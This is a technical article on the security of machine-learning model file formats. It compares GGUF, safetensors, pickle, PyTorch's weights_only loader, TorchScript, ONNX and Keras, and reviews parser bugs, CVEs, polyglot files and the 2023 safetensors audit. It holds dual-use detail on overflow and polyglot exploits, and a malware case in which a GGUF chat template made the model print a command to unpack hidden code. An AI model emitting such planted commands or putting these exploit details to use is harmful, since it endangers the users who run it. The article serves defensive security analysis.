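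Several of these checks are recent. According to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8146*, a single llama.cpp build added protection against oversized strings and arrays, a comparison of array lengths with the file's size, and several checks for integer overflow. The check on a tensor's size in bytes matters because llama.cpp uses that size in later memory checks. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes how an overflow in the size calculation let a file bypass those memory checks.

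The 2025 copy of Firefox's GGUF reader on Searchfox lacks such limits. It reads a string's length and requests that much memory before finding out whether the file has enough bytes. It also reserves space for all the tensor descriptions as soon as it reads their number, so a very short file can make it request an enormous amount of memory. The April 2026 reader adds the descriptions one at a time and stops when the file ends.

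A bounds check can itself overflow. When Firefox's copy reads from memory rather than a file, it checks a string by adding its length to the current position and comparing the sum with the buffer's size. If the length is close to 2⁶⁴, the sum wraps round to a small number and passes. Subtracting the current position from the buffer's size and comparing the string's length with the result avoids this overflow. llama.cpp's developers later added their own function for reading from memory, and the release notes on NewReleases include a fix for an offset overflow in it.

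The April 2026 reader has a similar weakness with dimensions of zero. To check whether a tensor has too many elements, it divides the largest signed 64-bit integer by the second, third and fourth dimensions. Before this check it rejects negative dimensions but not zeros, and integer division by zero crashes a program on Intel and AMD processors. A tensor with no elements is harmless in itself, so a reader can either reject it or handle it before dividing.

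The counts in a file need their own limit, even if the file is long enough to hold everything it declares. llama.cpp's reader checks for duplicate names by comparing each tensor's name with all the earlier ones. A million tensors, whose descriptions would fit in less than 30 MB, would require about 500 billion comparisons. A reader can avoid this by refusing implausible counts or by using a hash table, which finds duplicates without comparing every pair.

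### Alignment and file length

Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), the result of an automated audit by Nous Research's Hermes Agent, rates the lack of an upper limit on alignment as critical and warns of out-of-bounds reads. With an alignment of 2³¹, the tensor data of a tiny file would start 2 GiB in, past the file's end, and each tensor would count as at least 2 GiB. However, on a 64-bit computer the reader calculates these positions correctly, and when it loads the data itself, it rejects any read longer than the rest of the file. Wasted memory is the more likely harm, because the reader requests memory for all the tensors before it makes that check. Openwall's suggested limit of 1 MiB would be a simple fix, though a reader should also compare the tensors' total size with the file's length before requesting memory.

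The reader also has a mode that describes the tensors but leaves the calling program to load their data. In this mode it returns successfully even if the data is missing, so the calling program has to check, for each tensor, that the start of the data section plus the tensor's offset and size does not exceed the file's length.

### Where programs disagree about a valid file

The llama.cpp reader is stricter than the GGUF specification in some ways and more lenient in others. The specification allows arrays inside arrays and any alignment that is a multiple of 8, but the reader rejects nested arrays and some of those alignments, such as 24. The specification limits tensor names to 64 bytes, but the reader normally accepts only 63 because it needs the last byte for a terminator. However, it accepts an alignment of 4, which the specification forbids, and treats any nonzero Boolean as true, although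 only 0 and 1 are valid.

The specification and llama.cpp's reader differ most on tensor offsets. The specification requires only that each offset be a multiple of the alignment, so tensors could appear in any order, with gaps or even overlaps. The reader requires tensors to follow one another in the order of their descriptions, with only padding in between. This is much like the rule against gaps that safetensors was about to adopt when one participant in the original discussion complained about it.

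GGUF also has no field for byte order. llama.cpp guesses it from the version number, since a 3 read in the wrong order becomes 50,331,648. Anyone who wants to write a file that every program accepts should follow the stricter rule in each case.

Llama.cpp's Python reader, which many conversion and inspection tools use, is separate from the C++ program and has its own checks. It began rejecting duplicate keys in build b8146, and according to Openwall, it still had no limit on the number of dimensions in May 2026. A file that passes inspection in Python may therefore fail in the C++ program, or the reverse.

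A file can pass these readers' structural checks and still contain invalid metadata. The arrays of token scores and types must be as long as the array of tokens, and each special token's ID must be less than that length. If the attention head size is missing, the program calculates it by dividing by `attention.head_count`, which therefore must not be 0. Programs also need to check the type of each setting before using it. By convention, most counts are 64-bit integers, but some files use 32-bit ones, and the specification recommends accepting both.

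### Compared with safetensors

A safetensors file describes only tensors, apart from free text that the library ignores. A GGUF file also contains the network's settings, the tokenizer and the chat template. This is convenient because nobody can lose the tokenizer or pair the weights with the wrong one, but a program that loads the file must check the meaning of dozens of values as well as the file's structure. Models distributed as safetensors keep the same settings in separate JSON files, so a complete loader still has to check them, but the code that parses the weights does not.

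A GGUF parser also relies on more binary fields than a safetensors parser does. In the 288-byte example, 11 fields determine how much the parser reads next: the two counts, five string lengths, two value types and two numbers of dimensions. The 152-byte safetensors file has one such field, the length of the header. The safetensors library passes the header text to a general JSON parser. That parser has complications too, but it also has many other users who would notice its faults.

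In GGUF, a mistake in one length makes a parser read everything after it from the wrong position. Openwall's demonstration file for the alignment problem accidentally gives the length of the key `general.alignment` as 16, but the key has 17 characters. A parser would read the key without its final "t" and take that letter as the first byte of the next field, the value type. The result is type 1,652, which does not exist, so llama.cpp's reader would reject the file before it read the alignment value.

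GGUF has no field for the total length of its descriptions, so a program that inspects a model over the web cannot fetch them in two requests, as it can with safetensors. It has to download part of the file, parse it, and fetch more if the descriptions continue.

llama.cpp's reader accepts a file with any number of bytes after the last tensor, whereas the safetensors reader rejects a file with even one. llama.cpp's reader calculates the size of the data section, which is 96 bytes in the example, but never checks that the file ends there. It also skips the padding without checking that it is all zeros. An inspector can find extra bytes by adding the start of the data section to its size, here 192 + 96 = 288, and comparing the result with the file's length. Any bytes beyond that point belong to no tensor and need to be examined separately, as does any nonzero padding.

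## Choosing a format by what a file can make the loader do

A safetensors or GGUF file can make its loader run code only by exploiting a bug in the loader. Many other model formats let a file do more by design. From most to least power, a file may be able to make the loader call any function, make it call only functions on an approved list, describe a computation that another program carries out, or only hold data. The loader's settings matter too, because the same PyTorch file can make the loader call any function under one setting and only approved functions under another.

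### Files that can call any function

Pickle and joblib files can make the loader run arbitrary code, as can files from PyTorch's `torch.save` when a program loads them without restrictions. Joblib, a Python package often used to save scikit-learn models, stores large arrays more efficiently than plain pickle, but its files are no safer.

Such a file can call functions when it loads, and it also builds the objects that the model uses when it runs. An attacker can therefore also plant a change that has no effect until someone uses the model to make a prediction.

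Widely used software still has this problem. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular library of vision models, which did not properly validate checkpoints. A malicious checkpoint could run code as soon as a user opened it. Version 1.0.26 fixed the flaw.

### Files that can call functions from a list

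A program can read pickle-based PyTorch files more safely by calling `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch's documentation page *Serialization semantics* explains that `torch.save` has written ZIP archives since version 1.6. In each archive, `data.pkl` holds the pickled structure, which is usually a state dict (a dictionary that maps names to tensors). The `data` folder holds the numbers in blocks called storages, and several tensors can share one storage.

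With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch replaces Python's unpickler with its own, which works like this:

1. It goes through the instructions in `data.pkl` one at a time and builds objects on a stack, as Python's pickle machine does.
2. When an instruction names a function or class, the unpickler looks the name up in a list and never imports anything. The list includes the functions that rebuild tensors and a few simple types, such as Python's `OrderedDict`.
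3. If the name is not on the list, loading stops with an error. The "hello world" pickle from the Python documentation fails here, before it can run its command.
4. When an instruction calls a function, the unpickler checks that the function is an allowed one.

Users can add names to the list of allowed functions and types, but PyTorch may then call the added functions with arguments from the file, so a careless addition can undo the protection. A helper function reports which names in a checkpoint are missing from the list, but it reads the file without executing it, so it misses types that appear only during loading.

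PyTorch made this mode the default in version 2.6, after warning users since version 2.4, according to PyTorch's *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default in the nightlies*. Programs can still turn it off, and the error message for a forbidden name lists turning it off as the first suggestion, with a warning to do so only for trusted files. An administrator who cannot edit every program can set the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which overrides the setting in each call to `torch.load`.

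### How weights_only has failed

The list protects only files that go through the restricted unpickler. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, `torch.load` also accepted files in TorchScript, a format that stores a model's program along with its weights. It passed these files to a separate loader even when the caller had set `weights_only=True`. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025), Zhou and Song describe how they noticed this and used the TorchScript engine to run code of their choice. OSV's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

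PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6 by making `torch.load` refuse TorchScript files when `weights_only` is on. Version 2.6 came out in January 2025 and the public record of the flaw in April, so anyone who had upgraded for the new default already had the fix. The attack bypassed the list of what `weights_only` allows, so it does not show that the list allowed too much.

A flaw published in January 2026 was in the restricted unpickler itself. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) gives two causes, both of which can corrupt memory and may let an attacker run code:

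- The unpickler applied an instruction meant for adding entries to a dictionary to objects that were not dictionaries.
- It did not check that a storage's declared size matched the data in the archive.

Suppose `data.pkl` declares a storage of one million 32-bit numbers, but the archive holds only 16 bytes for it, enough for four numbers. If PyTorch creates a tensor of the declared size anyway, reading the fifth number is an out-of-bounds access. The safetensors reader rejects a file with the same size mismatch because it compares each tensor's shape with its offsets.

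PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes the flaw, according to *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes what looks like the same size mismatch. Cherny reported it in December 2025, and PyTorch closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after the CVE appeared. Cherny does not mention the CVE or a fixed version, so it is unclear whether 2.10.0 covers every case in the report.

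PyTorch's decision fits its documented policy. In October 2025, PyTorch added a warning that `weights_only` does not prevent denial of service, such as when a file exhausts memory, and might not prevent memory corruption. Even a successful load can produce objects that cause memory errors later. For example, a program might use positions from the file to build a sparse tensor, which stores only its nonzero entries and their positions. An invalid position can then cause an out-of-bounds read or write.

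Comparitech's newsletter *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports a new attack through TorchScript, presented at the Black Hat Asia 2026 conference, in which researchers reached a memory flaw despite `weights_only=True` and attacked a live deployment of the search software OpenSearch. The newsletter omits the deployment's PyTorch version, which may predate the 2025 fix.

`weights_only` is still useful because it requires an attacker to find a bug that the developers have not fixed, while unrestricted loading can be exploited without one. PyTorch 2.14 also extended the mode to the functions that training processes use to send each other Python objects (PyTorch, 2026). But the unpickler has to follow instructions from the file, which makes it harder to get right than a parser that only reads names, shapes and offsets.

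A loader can also read these files cautiously without the setting. The library for zTensor, a competing tensor format, has its own pickle reader in Rust, which recognizes only the instructions needed to reconstruct tensors and extracts the tensors' descriptions.

### Files that describe a computation

Some formats store the calculations as well as the weights, so a model can run without its original Python code. A program called a runtime carries out the calculations using built-in operators, such as matrix multiplication. These operators mainly determine what a file can make the runtime do.

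TorchScript files contain functions in a restricted form of Python, which PyTorch's interpreter runs. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-TCHST-301* warns that these functions and the pickle files stored with them can contain suspicious code that runs with the model. Some of it can run during loading, because a TorchScript object may define a method that restores its state. The functions cannot import arbitrary Python modules, but the built-in operators include ones that read and write files. The documented failure is again CVE-2025-32434, and a program that calls the TorchScript loader directly still lets the file run code this way. PyTorch has deprecated TorchScript in favor of newer ways to export models.

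A TensorFlow SavedModel is a folder with a graph of operators, the weights and any extra files the model needs. Loading it can run an initialization step defined in the graph, and running the model executes the rest of the graph. Some TensorFlow operators can read and write files, and TensorFlow's security policy treats an untrusted model as untrusted code. CVE-2020-26271 was a bug in how TensorFlow built the graph. TensorFlow did not check that a connection between two operators referred to an existing output and input, so a faulty SavedModel could cause an out-of-bounds read.

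Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, saves a description of the layers along with their weights. When loading a file, it finds the Python classes named in the description and uses them to create the layers. One type of layer, Lambda, can contain compiled Python code, which Keras blocks by default through a setting called safe mode. But CVE-2025-1550, a flaw in the loader, let the description name arbitrary Python functions, which Keras would call even in safe mode. Keras 3.9 fixed this, and version 3.11 fixed a later bypass. Although the format is designed to describe layers, these flaws let a file do nearly as much as a pickle can.

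ONNX is a format for moving models between machine-learning libraries. An ONNX file holds a graph of standard operators, which do arithmetic and can include loops and branches but cannot read or write files. Loading the file normally prepares the graph, which then executes when the user runs the model. Operators outside the standard set need compiled code that the user installs separately.

An ONNX file can, however, refer to other files that hold its tensor data. The ONNX Python package accepted paths that led outside the model's folder (CVE-2022-25882), so a model could make it read unrelated files on the same computer. The first fix could be bypassed (CVE-2024-27318). An attacker could also make a model give wrong answers to particular inputs by adding a branch to its graph, without changing the weights.

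### Files that hold only data

A NumPy `.npy` file contains a short description of one array, followed by its values. An `.npz` file is a ZIP archive of such arrays. If pickling is off, NumPy reads the description and values without running any code from the file. NumPy can also store arrays of arbitrary Python objects, which it pickles. Its load function accepted these by default until version 1.16.3 in 2019, and CVE-2019-6446 records that default as a vulnerability. A program can still set `allow_pickle=True`, which lets a file run arbitrary code when it is loaded.

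The documented failure in safetensors is that the library did not compare tensor offsets with the total size of the data, which Trail of Bits found in 2023. GGUF has had several similar parsing errors, and criminals have also used GGUF files to carry malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes files with a Windows program hidden at the end and a chat template that made the model print a command to unpack it. Loading these files did not start the hidden program, so the attacker still needed someone to run the command.

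Whichever of these formats a model uses, the program that loads it runs its own code, but on numbers from the file. Keys's *AI Security at Scale* describes a case in GPTQModel, a library for quantized models, where values from a checkpoint caused an out-of-bounds read on the GPU. The read happened in the code that expands compressed weights, which no check on the file's layout would cover.

### The formats compared

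The first step in judging a downloaded file is to find out what it is. Casey and colleagues did this for thousands of files by looking at their contents instead of their extensions. The table below uses their rules, plus GGUF's signature:

| Start of the file | Likely format |
|---|---|
| `93`, then "NUMPY" | NumPy array |
| `89`, then "HDF" | HDF5, a scientific data format that Keras uses |
| `80` | Pickle, joblib or an old PyTorch file |
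| "PK", `03 04` | ZIP archive: TorchScript if it contains `constants.pkl` or a `code` folder with `__torch__` inside, otherwise `torch.save` or NumPy |
| An 8-byte length, then JSON | Safetensors |
| "GGUF" | GGUF |

These signs help sort files but do not prove that a file is harmless. Files in the oldest versions of pickle do not begin with `80`, newer Keras files are also ZIP archives, and ONNX has no signature.

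The next table describes what each format allows by design, leaving aside parser bugs. FP8 means 8-bit floating-point numbers.

| Format and setting | Code at load | Stored computation | References to outside files | Lazy loading | Size limit | Low-precision types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Any function | Whatever the objects do | Any, through function calls | Joblib can map arrays | None | Depends on the objects |
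| `torch.save`, unrestricted | Any function | Whatever the objects do | Any, through function calls | Yes, with `mmap` | None | bfloat16, FP8 |
| `torch.save`, `weights_only` | Listed functions | None | None | Yes, with `mmap` | None | bfloat16, FP8 |
| TorchScript | TorchScript functions | Full program | Through file operators | Not in the usual loader | None | bfloat16, FP8 |
| SavedModel | Initialization operators | Graph | Weights, extra files, file operators | Single variables | 2 GB for the usual graph file | bfloat16, FP8 |
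| Keras, safe mode | Code that creates layers | Layers and connections | HDF5 allows them | With HDF5 tools | None | bfloat16, by a workaround |
| ONNX | None | Graph | Tensor data | For data in outside files | 2 GB, not counting outside files | bfloat16, FP8, 4-bit |
| NumPy, pickling off | None | None | None | `.npy` by mapping, `.npz` by array | None | 16-bit floats, but no bfloat16 |
| Safetensors | None | None | None (a separate index lists shards) | Yes | 100 MB for the header | bfloat16 and floats of 4, 6 and 8 bits |
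| GGUF | None | Chat template only | Other parts of a split model | Yes | None | bfloat16 and quantized types below 2 bits |

### Testing the safetensors project's own table

An early README from the Safetensors project compares the format with eight others and calls the result a "very personal and probably biased view". Safetensors gets a tick in every column except flexibility, which means the ability to store custom code. The columns favor Safetensors because they cover properties its author wanted, such as lazy loading and layout control, but not whether a file can hold a nested training state or run without separate model code.

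The table's entry for pickle is still right about safety, but its cross for lazy loading is out of date because PyTorch has since added the `mmap` option. ONNX gets a cross for its 2 GB limit, but the table doesn't mention that tensors can be stored in external files. NumPy gets a cross for file size, although `.npy` has no such limit and current versions of NumPy write `.npz` files in the large-file version of ZIP. The question marks for NumPy's lazy and zero-copy loading can also be resolved, since programs can memory-map `.npy` files.

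The "safe" column needs the most care. It shows whether one can use a randomly downloaded file and "expect not to run arbitrary code", and it gives a tick to H5 (HDF5), SavedModel, ONNX and NumPy. Casey and colleagues list ONNX, NumPy and H5 with pickle as formats that let an attacker inject code. Neither grouping is precise enough to choose by. NumPy belongs with pickle only when pickling is on. HDF5 itself holds data, but Keras models in HDF5 files can contain Lambda layers, and Keras did not apply safe mode to those files until version 3.11.3. Listing ONNX with pickle overstates the danger, because ONNX has no instruction for calling Python functions. SavedModel is riskier than its tick implies because of what TensorFlow's operators can do.

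A later copy of the Safetensors README adds a row for PaddlePaddle, a Chinese machine-learning library, and mentions FP8, but it still leaves out GGUF. The table still explains fairly well why the author wanted a new format, but it's a poor guide to choosing among the alternatives today.

### Which format to use

Safetensors is the best default for publishing weights for others, because readers do not have to trust the publisher to load the numbers and most libraries support the format. The file does not store the architecture, so the publisher should, if possible, choose one that readers' libraries already support. If many readers will use llama.cpp, a GGUF version is worth publishing as well. ONNX is reasonable when readers need the computation as well as the weights, but they then have to trust the graph and keep any external files with it.

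Safetensors also doesn't record which tensors share memory, as PyTorch's format does. Some models use one tensor in two places, and the safetensors library's ordinary save function for PyTorch refuses to save them. A separate function stores one copy and restores the link when it loads the model. However, `torch.save` can include data the user didn't mean to publish. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, it saves a five-element slice of a 999-element tensor by writing all 999 values to the file, where safetensors would write only the slice.

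**Running a model on a laptop.** Flavio Copes' *Safetensors and GGUF* recommends using the format the program expects. For llama.cpp and programs built on it, that is GGUF. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits per weight but about 4 GB at Q4_0's 4.5 bits. In exchange, the user loses some accuracy and a convenient starting point for further training. They also rely on a C++ parser with a history of memory errors, so they should keep the program up to date and get the file from a publisher they trust. If the program accepts safetensors and the model fits in memory, using safetensors avoids the GGUF parser but requires separate configuration and tokenizer files.

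To resume training later, a program has to save more than the weights. Adam, a common optimizer (the method that adjusts the weights), keeps two extra numbers for every weight. For 7 billion weights, that is 56 GB if each number has 32 bits. The program also has to save settings such as the learning rate, often in nested dictionaries and lists.

For one's own checkpoints, the simplest choice is to save state dicts with `torch.save` and load them with `weights_only=True` in PyTorch 2.10 or later. This keeps the nested structure but gives up the simpler parser of a data-only format. Saving state dicts instead of whole Python objects also means adding fewer names to the loader's allowlist, though some training software still needs additions. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents such a list for its Megatron library, along with a separate restricted unpickler for extra FP8 data.

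Checkpoints on shared storage need this protection even if they never leave the organization. PyTorch's notice about the new default illustrates the danger of pickle with an attack on large computing clusters by an intern at ByteDance. To avoid pickle for its tensors, a team can store the weights and the optimizer's tensors as safetensors and put the remaining settings in JSON, but its code must then flatten the nested structure when saving and rebuild it when loading. PyTorch 2.8 added safetensors support to its distributed checkpointing tools, which reduces the work of saving and loading tensors when training across several machines. The team must still decide how to store the rest of the training state.

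## Auditing the safetensors library

The safety of a data-only format also depends on the program that reads it. Most of the public evidence about the safetensors library comes from a review by the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-model company Stability AI planned to make safetensors their default format and wanted outsiders to check the library first.

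Accounts differ slightly on who commissioned the audit. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) states that EleutherAI engaged Trail of Bits, whose catalogue entry for Safetensors names the same client. The sponsors' announcement, published by EleutherAI, says that Hugging Face ordered the audit in collaboration with the other two sponsors. All three had reason to want a good result, but they agreed to publish the full report.

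### Two people for one week

Two consultants worked on the review from 20 to 24 March, a total of two person-weeks. They delivered a draft on 27 March, reviewed Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April and delivered the final report on 3 May. They examined one version of the Rust library and its Python bindings, the code that lets Python programs use it. The library is about 400 lines long, according to Hugging Face's documentation, so two people could read all of it in a week.

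The consultants wanted to know whether an attacker could use the library to run code or crash a program, and whether the library validated its input well enough. They also asked whether it had enough tests for malicious input, and whether the specification was clear enough to prevent polyglot files and parser differentials. A parser differential occurs when two parsers read different contents from the same file.

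Besides reading the code, the consultants used nine tools. Clippy and Dylint look for faulty patterns in Rust code. The consultants wrote their own Semgrep rules to find places where the program might stop abruptly or cut off large integers. Other tools counted the code that bypasses Rust's memory protections, measured which lines the tests ran, checked Python types, and looked for outdated or vulnerable dependencies.

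The report rates seven areas of the code:

| Area | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety and error handling | Strong | No `unsafe` code in the Rust library and little in the Python bindings |
| Complexity management | Satisfactory | Clear structure with little duplication |
| Maintenance | Moderate | Most Python dependencies had no version limits |
| Testing | Moderate | Few tests used malicious input |
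| Arithmetic | Weak | Most calculations had no overflow checks, even on numbers from the file |
| Data handling | Weak | Several checks were missing or insufficient |
| Documentation | Weak | The description of the format left important questions open |

The library's memory safety, which was rated strong, limits the damage from flaws in the areas rated weak. A Rust program that tries to read past the end of a block of memory normally panics, meaning it stops with an error. Only code marked `unsafe` can skip this protection. A wrong size in the safetensors library was therefore likely to cause only a crash.

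### The ten findings

None of the ten findings was of high severity. Three were medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined.

| No. | Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reader does not compare tensor offsets with the length of the data | Medium | Added the check |
| 2 | Size calculations can overflow | Medium | Added overflow checks |
| 3 | The library allows empty tensors | Informational | Banned them, then reversed the ban |
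| 4 | The library does not check requests for part of a tensor against its shape | Low | Added the check |
| 5 | Too few tests use malicious input | Medium | Added tests and validation |
| 6 | Writing a file can panic if the header cannot be converted to JSON | Informational | Made the function return an error |
| 7 | Unclear JSON rules can cause parser differentials | Low | Improved the documentation |
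| 8 | A conversion script can run code from pickle files | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation step |
| 9 | Most Python dependencies have no version limits | Low | Set version limits |
| 10 | The library does not check for NaN or infinite values | Informational | Documented this |

The auditors counted every finding except number 3 as resolved, but for findings 7, 8 and 10 this meant a change to the documentation or a warning, and the behavior stayed the same.

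Finding 5, rated medium, concerns missing tests, so only two of the medium findings are faults in the code. Finding 6 is a precaution, because the auditors could not construct an input that triggered the panic.

### Data after the last tensor

The safetensors reader that the auditors examined checked that each tensor began where the previous one ended, but not that the last one ended at the end of the file, so anyone could append a second file. A ZIP archive still works with other data before it, so a safetensors file with a ZIP archive appended was valid in both formats.

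Keras also uses ZIP for its models, so an attacker could append a backdoored Keras model to a harmless safetensors model. A program that recognized the file as safetensors would load the harmless model, while one that recognized it as Keras would load the backdoored one. Dahlgren and colleagues built working polyglots that combined safetensors with Keras, PDF, ZIP and TFRecords, a TensorFlow data format. They distributed these files inside the report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

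The missing check also let a file with too little data load normally, and the program panicked only when it tried to use a missing tensor.

The fix rejects both kinds of file, and the version 0.7.0 source code includes a test for each (Docs.rs, *tensor.rs*). The fix would have stopped the method used in the GGUF malware campaign described by Düzgün, which relied on bytes after the last tensor.

The auditors describe a second way to make a polyglot, which this fix does not affect. A safetensors file begins with its header length, so an attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature. The limit on header size rules out most signatures but not all. If a file starts with the four-byte ZIP signature followed by four zeros, the header length is 67,324,752 bytes, which is under the limit of 100,000,000. A program that identifies files by their first four bytes would take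 it for a ZIP archive. The opening bytes of a GGUF file would give a header length of about 14 billion bytes, which the reader rejects. The auditors advise considering this before changing the limit.

### Sizes that wrap round to zero

The library calculated each tensor's size with ordinary multiplication, which in the release version of a Rust program wraps round without an error.

*safetensors-poc* (Gachara, 2026) gives an example that is not in the audit report. It uses the shape [2³², 2³²], whose element count wraps round to 0. If the tensor's BEGIN and END offsets are equal, its data length is also 0, so the sizes appear to match. The reader then accepts a tensor that supposedly has 18 quintillion elements but contains no data, and the program panics when it asks for part of the tensor.

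Hugging Face fixed the calculation in the reader, but the same unchecked multiplication remained in a function that creates a view of a tensor from a shape and some data. Gachara found it in a development version of 0.8.0 and rated it as high severity. That rating seems too high for ordinary use, because in version 0.7.0 the reader checks the shapes in a file before it creates any views, and it does not create them with this function. A program is at risk only if it passes a shape from an untrusted source directly to the function. Still, the auditors had recommended checked arithmetic for all untrusted values, and Hugging Face did not apply it everywhere.

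*SafeTensors C++ Integer Overflow PoC* describes the same mistake in safetensors-cpp, a separate parser written in C++, where it does more harm. If a tensor's shape is chosen so that the multiplication wraps around to 4, the parser allocates 16 bytes. A program that then processes the tensor at its declared shape writes past the end of that memory. The official library rejects the file.

### One file, two models

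Two programs can load different weights from the same file if its header lists a tensor's name twice, because the JSON standards do not specify which entry to use. Python's built-in parser keeps the last value, while a popular Go parser keeps the first. Inspecting such a file with one program does not show what the other will load.

In version 0.7.0, the official library rejects a repeated field within a tensor's entry, such as a second `dtype`, but not a repeated tensor name. The source code on Docs.rs therefore only partly supports Dahlgren and colleagues' statement that the library rejects duplicate keys.

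Hugging Face responded by documenting more rules. An early Safetensors README described the layout in a few lines and didn't mention duplicates, empty tensors or gaps, all of which the later README covers. The auditors had also asked which subset of JSON the format permits, but the later README still leaves this to serde_json. They had warned against this because a change in serde_json could change which safetensors files are valid.

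A newer parser differential concerns how the header starts. The specification requires the first character to be `{`. A file check that Naghsh Nilchi wrote for Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis, enforces this rule, but the official reader allows whitespace first. If programs start to write headers with leading whitespace, Galaxy will fail to recognize files that the official library loads.

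### The script for leaving pickle

The repository included a script, `convert.py`, that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. It loaded each PyTorch file by calling `torch.load` without `weights_only=True`, so a malicious model could run code on the computer doing the conversion. The script's documentation explained that the safetensors file could not contain code, but did not mention the risk of loading the PyTorch file.

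The auditors left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its hub or, if it did, how it protected the system. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, later reported that Hugging Face's public conversion service used the script, and showed how to attack the service.

The auditors recommended adding a warning in the short term, which Hugging Face did. For the long term, they advised turning on `weights_only` if possible or removing the script. A warning helps a person who runs the script by hand, but nobody sees it when an automated service runs the script. Turning on `weights_only` would have been much better, although the TorchScript flaw let attackers bypass it until PyTorch 2.6.

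### Property tests and empty tensors

The auditors also wrote property tests, in which the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input and a tool generates random inputs to look for exceptions. If the tool finds one, it searches for the simplest input that still breaks the rule.

The main rule was that writing tensors to a file and reading them back should give the same tensors. The auditors tested this in Rust with 100 random sets of tensors and in Python with random NumPy arrays. The Rust test passed only if they assumed that no dimension was 0, which the specification did not require. The Python test also needed extra assumptions, and the auditors cite it in support of finding 3.

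The auditors recommended rejecting empty tensors and tensors whose shape is an empty list. Hugging Face made this change and then reversed it, because PyTorch and other libraries produce models with empty tensors, which safetensors would have been unable to store. The report lists the fix as "impracticable".

Reversing the ban was reasonable because an empty tensor has no data to misread. *SafeTensors F002 Zero-Size Offset Bypass*, a later bug report, notes that an empty tensor can start at the same offset as a non-empty one. But the two share no bytes, and the report confirms that the reader still rejects overlaps between non-empty tensors.

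Hugging Face kept the Rust test. In version 0.7.0 it runs on 20 random cases, each with up to seven small tensors, and covers 19 of the library's 20 data types. This kind of test starts from valid tensors, so it can show that the library preserves them but not that it rejects malformed files. The library's existing tests executed over 87% of its lines but very few of its error-handling paths. Hugging Face filled much of this gap with handwritten tests, including ones for overflowing shapes and incomplete data.

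### Advice that Hugging Face declined

The auditors recommended two changes to the format itself. The first was to replace the JSON header with a custom binary one, described in a language from which a tool can generate parsers. That would have removed the disagreements about duplicate keys and unusual numbers. The second was to add a signature and a version number before more people adopted the format.

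Safetensors still had none of these in July 2026, according to Hugging Face's description of the format. The sponsors promised version 1.0 of the library "in the near future", but by 24 September 2026 Patry and colleagues had only reached a release candidate for 0.9.0, according to their release history.

The signature would have been the more valuable change because it would have stopped attackers from using the first bytes to imitate another format, though they could still have appended a ZIP archive. The case for a binary header is weaker, since a binary parser has to handle lengths and types that a JSON library now handles. Both changes have become much harder to make. Existing readers could not open files with a new signature, which is why the auditors wanted it added early.

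### What the sponsors reported

EleutherAI's announcement says that "no critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution was found". This is accurate for how the library reads safetensors files. The audit report does not contain that sentence, and its severity scale has no "critical" level. Its summary says that the audit found "significant flaws that could impact system confidentiality, integrity, or availability".

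The announcement mentions the polyglot files, the unclear specification and the new tests, but not the conversion script, which "is vulnerable to arbitrary code execution" according to the title of finding 8. A reader of the announcement might conclude that the audit found no way to run code anywhere in the project.

The auditors also warn that a time-limited review cannot list every flaw, and they checked the fixes only in specific areas. Later descriptions omit such limits. According to the Safetensors project page on PyTorch's website, loading a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine", which is true only if the parser has no exploitable bugs.

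### The record since 2023

The 2023 review still seems to be the only full outside audit of the library. Brown later reviewed version 0.3.3 for Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, and judged that version suitable for software that handles untrusted input. The one-line published explanation is that the library has no unsafe code and only serializes tensors.

In June 2026, the security company Snyk's vulnerability database listed no direct vulnerabilities in the Python package. This is only mildly reassuring, because the database also omits the flaws that Trail of Bits found. Developers often fix a crash without requesting a CVE, so an empty list does not mean that every version was sound. Version 0.3.0, released on 3 March 2023, has none of the audit's fixes. The next stable release, 0.3.1, came out the day before the auditors reviewed the fixes.

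Individual researchers have continued to report problems. Besides the reports on overflow and empty tensors, *Vulnerability Report* describes headers that stay below the size limit but contain so many entries that they are slow to parse. It recommends limiting the number of tensors, which would be sensible for a service that loads files from strangers. None of these reports about the official library describes a way to run code.

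Some faults fall outside the normal scope of a security review. According to the release notes on GitHub, version 0.8.0 fixed a bug in which a program could request every eighth column of a tensor and receive every column, without an error. The bug affected programs that used safetensors itself, rather than PyTorch or PaddlePaddle, to select part of a tensor.

The audit is good evidence that a safetensors file had no easy way to run code in the version examined. The library was small, the auditors had its source code, and Rust's protections covered nearly all of it. The evidence is weaker for current versions. Since 0.8.0, the library can load tensors directly into GPU buffers on Apple computers and pass that memory to PyTorch. A new audit should start with this code, because Rust code that calls such outside interfaces normally needs `unsafe` sections, where the protections behind the audit's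 best rating do not apply.

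## Testing a parser with malformed files

Loading ordinary models would not reveal the missing checks that Trail of Bits found in safetensors. Finding such gaps takes deliberately malformed files, usually far more than a person could write. A fuzzer generates these files automatically, runs the parser on each one and checks for failures. Most fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the code each file reaches and make further changes to the files that reach new parts.

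### Choosing the entry point

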